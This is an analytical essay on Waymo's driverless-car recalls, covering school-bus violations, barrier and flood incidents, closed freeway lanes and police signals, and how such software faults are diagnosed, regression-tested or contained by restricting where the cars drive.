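The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between the start of the school year and 20 November, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin district complained that five of its 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

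Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after that date.

The best-documented later case, from 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus.

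The November update could not have prevented this. It made the car stay stopped for a bus with active signals, but the agent answered that the signals were not active. The requirement also apparently let the car proceed after one mistaken answer. The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin and intends to issue safety recommendations.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the filing that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, and that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

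Without dates and totals, "a majority" is compatible with quite different histories. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If incidents continued evenly through those 35 weeks, a majority could fall in that period even with a 70% drop in the weekly rate. If they stopped in March, as Waymo's reply suggests, most of them fell in the 14 or so school weeks after the fix. In that case, the weekly rate in those weeks was still at least about 60% of its earlier level, and whatever ended the incidents came after the November update.

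Waymo's statement is decent evidence if it is complete. Twelve citations in seven weeks is about 1.7 a week. There were roughly 20 school weeks in April, May and the new school year up to early November. By the earlier arithmetic for failure-free hours, 20 weeks without a citation rule out a rate above 3/20, or 0.15 a week, so the rate would have fallen by more than 90%. This assumes that police and school cameras caught offenders as often as before. Some violations also go uncited, including the event that Waymo's monitoring found on 22 September.

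### Barriers, water, closed lanes and hand signals

Several of Waymo's other recalls are harder to diagnose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a May 2025 recall that followed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier "or" how it responded, and gives no more specific cause. A programmed requirement to avoid all obstacles, which an earlier section considered as a substitute for recognising pedestrians, would also have to cover a thin chain across a driveway.

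In April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) makes clear that the software detected water the car might not be able to cross. The car still went ahead at reduced speed.

In Phoenix, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Because the remedy addressed every suspected fault at once, it does not show which one caused the errors.

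Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

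The second recall filed that day followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. When an officer tells a human driver to wait, the driver will usually keep waiting even if a lorry passes between them. If nobody had stated how long a signal stays in force once the officer is out of sight, the specification was at fault, much as it was when designers forgot hidden pedestrians. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, two weeks before the recall became public.

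| Recall | Where the fault probably lay | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Prediction, and the ranking of two duties | Whether anyone chose that ranking |
| Chains and gates | Perception or response | Whether the software had detected each barrier before the car hit it |
| Flooded roads | Response | Whether the designers intended the car only to slow down |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Perception of the signs | Why the software did not recognise them |
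| Coned-off lanes near San Francisco | Perception, priorities or both | Which fault affected which car |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Whether the June faults had returned |
| Police hand signals | Possibly the specification | What the car was meant to do after losing sight of the officer |

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes highway patrol cars zigzagging slowly across all lanes with their lights on to clear a stretch of road ahead. This manoeuvre is an extreme case because hardly any written rule covers it. Hogan had never heard of it before moving to California, but stayed behind the police anyway. Hogan expects such cases to be solved "recall by recall". That may be right, but each recall so far has covered a situation only after cars had mishandled it in traffic.

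### A good average and a repeatedly broken rule

*Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Nothing in the recalls contradicts this finding.

Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had 180, or 82% fewer. The 25 violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta counted would not change this figure, because none of them caused a collision. Even if one had injured a child, the total would be 181, which is still about 82% fewer. A fault that appears only in rare situations and seldom leads to a crash barely changes an average over all driving, however often it recurs in those situations.

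The figure also pools many software releases. At two million miles a week, cars running the release with the school-bus fault drove perhaps 18 million miles during its nine weeks in wide use. That is about 7% of the distance in the analysis. If that release had had twice the injury rate of the others, it would have raised the overall figure by only about 7%.

Judging the fault requires knowing how many times the cars met a stopped school bus. The 25 violations would mean a failure rate of one in ten if there were 250 encounters, but one in a thousand if there were 25,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the recall report does not include it.

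In Waymo's defence, people break this law too. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. In January, the Waymo car was one of six vehicles to pass the same bus. Waymo's safety chief, quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025), said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A city that replaced all its human drivers with Waymo's cars might well have fewer injured children, even if the fault remained.

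A careless driver endangers the children on one route, whereas a fault in shared software exists in every car of the fleet, and the company can remove it from all of them. The company should therefore fix a known fault even when a low crash rate is a good reason to let the fleet keep driving. The law also requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus even when no child is visible, to protect any child who steps out from behind it. Waiting for a fault to show up in injury statistics would defeat that purpose.

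Injury crashes are also limited evidence of what went wrong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume*, Waymo reported minor injuries. The crash resembles the earlier example of a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles, and it would count as one injury crash whether the car had approached too fast or no driver could have stopped in time. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

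### From a violation to a tested correction

A company can correct only the faults it detects. Collision reports would not have revealed the school-bus fault because the cars hit nothing, and a car that passes a bus smoothly wouldn't trigger an alarm for hard braking. Waymo's monitoring did find some of these events. A television station's video and the cameras on Austin's buses that photograph passing cars revealed others. A team therefore needs a separate check for each traffic rule it wants to monitor, and a way for outsiders to report what the check misses.

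The next task is to classify the fault, and NHTSA's questions to Waymo are a useful checklist. For each incident, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned path, the paths it had predicted for other road users and any exchange with remote assistance. If the video didn't explain the behaviour, it asked Waymo to add views of perception and planning. Engineers can use these records to tell whether the car failed to detect the flashing lights or detected them and drove on.

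Developers should amend the requirement before changing the software, because the new text determines what counts as a successful fix. After the autumn of 2025, a requirement for school buses might be that the car stays stopped while the lights flash or the stop arm is out, even if the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The January incident makes another clause necessary, perhaps that a remote agent cannot release the car while the car's sensors still detect an extended stop arm. Each clause raises new questions. A bus may break down with its arm stuck out, or a police officer may wave the car past. NHTSA asked Waymo for these criteria, including whether and when a car may pass a stopped school bus.

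If the component is hand-written code, a programmer may be able to make the change directly by reversing the order of two rules. With a learned planner, the team has to change the examples, the labels or the reward and then retrain it, which may also alter behaviour that has nothing to do with buses.

After fixing a fault, a team must also test for regressions, meaning behaviour that used to be right and no longer is. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced one. It changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and some cars then failed to stay stopped for school buses. Tests of prediction alone might well have shown an improvement. After any change, a team should rerun its tests for every vehicle-level rule, including rules that seem unrelated to the change. Waymo also released the fix gradually, which limits the damage if a fix is faulty but leaves some cars with the old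 fault for longer.

Teams have to watch for recurrence for longer than they might hope. If Waymo's cars entered no closed freeway lanes between late June and October, the fault appeared to be fixed for three months, just before eleven new incidents in six weeks. A period without violations is evidence of a fix only if the cars kept meeting the situation that used to cause the fault, so a team should count encounters as well as violations. It also needs to classify each new violation by cause, because a recurring fault calls for a different response from a new fault with the same outcome, such as the remote agent's mistake.

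### Fixing a behaviour or withdrawing the function

A company can also stop its cars from driving where the fault occurs. On the day of the flooding incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This shrank the operational design domain, and Waymo called it an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

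Withdrawal doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. Waymo could take its cars off freeways in May without knowing whether they had failed to recognise the cones or had given them too little weight. Withdrawal also needs far less evidence than a repair, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But passengers lose part of the service, and the missing behaviour remains unspecified. The hazard may also reappear elsewhere, such as on a city street where cones close a lane.

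The Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo had reasonable grounds to object. The demand covered more than eight hours a day, and many of its passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who by Waymo's figures injure more people and who also pass school buses. No driver could guarantee perfect compliance. The district argued that it had already received one assurance and then recorded five more violations, and that children should not bear the risk while Waymo tested its next fix.

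The incidents after 17 November support the district's position. By then Waymo had a plausible diagnosis and had finished an update, but the violations continued. It could perhaps have kept its cars away from known bus stops at loading times, as it later kept them away from roads likely to flood. That would have disrupted service much less than a daily shutdown, although it might have missed buses that ran late or changed routes.

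Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, resumed it after changing how its cars responded to closures, and restricted it again in May. It updated the software and returned to freeways in June, then withdrew for a third time in November. Each withdrawal worked immediately but gave no evidence of whether the next repair would last.
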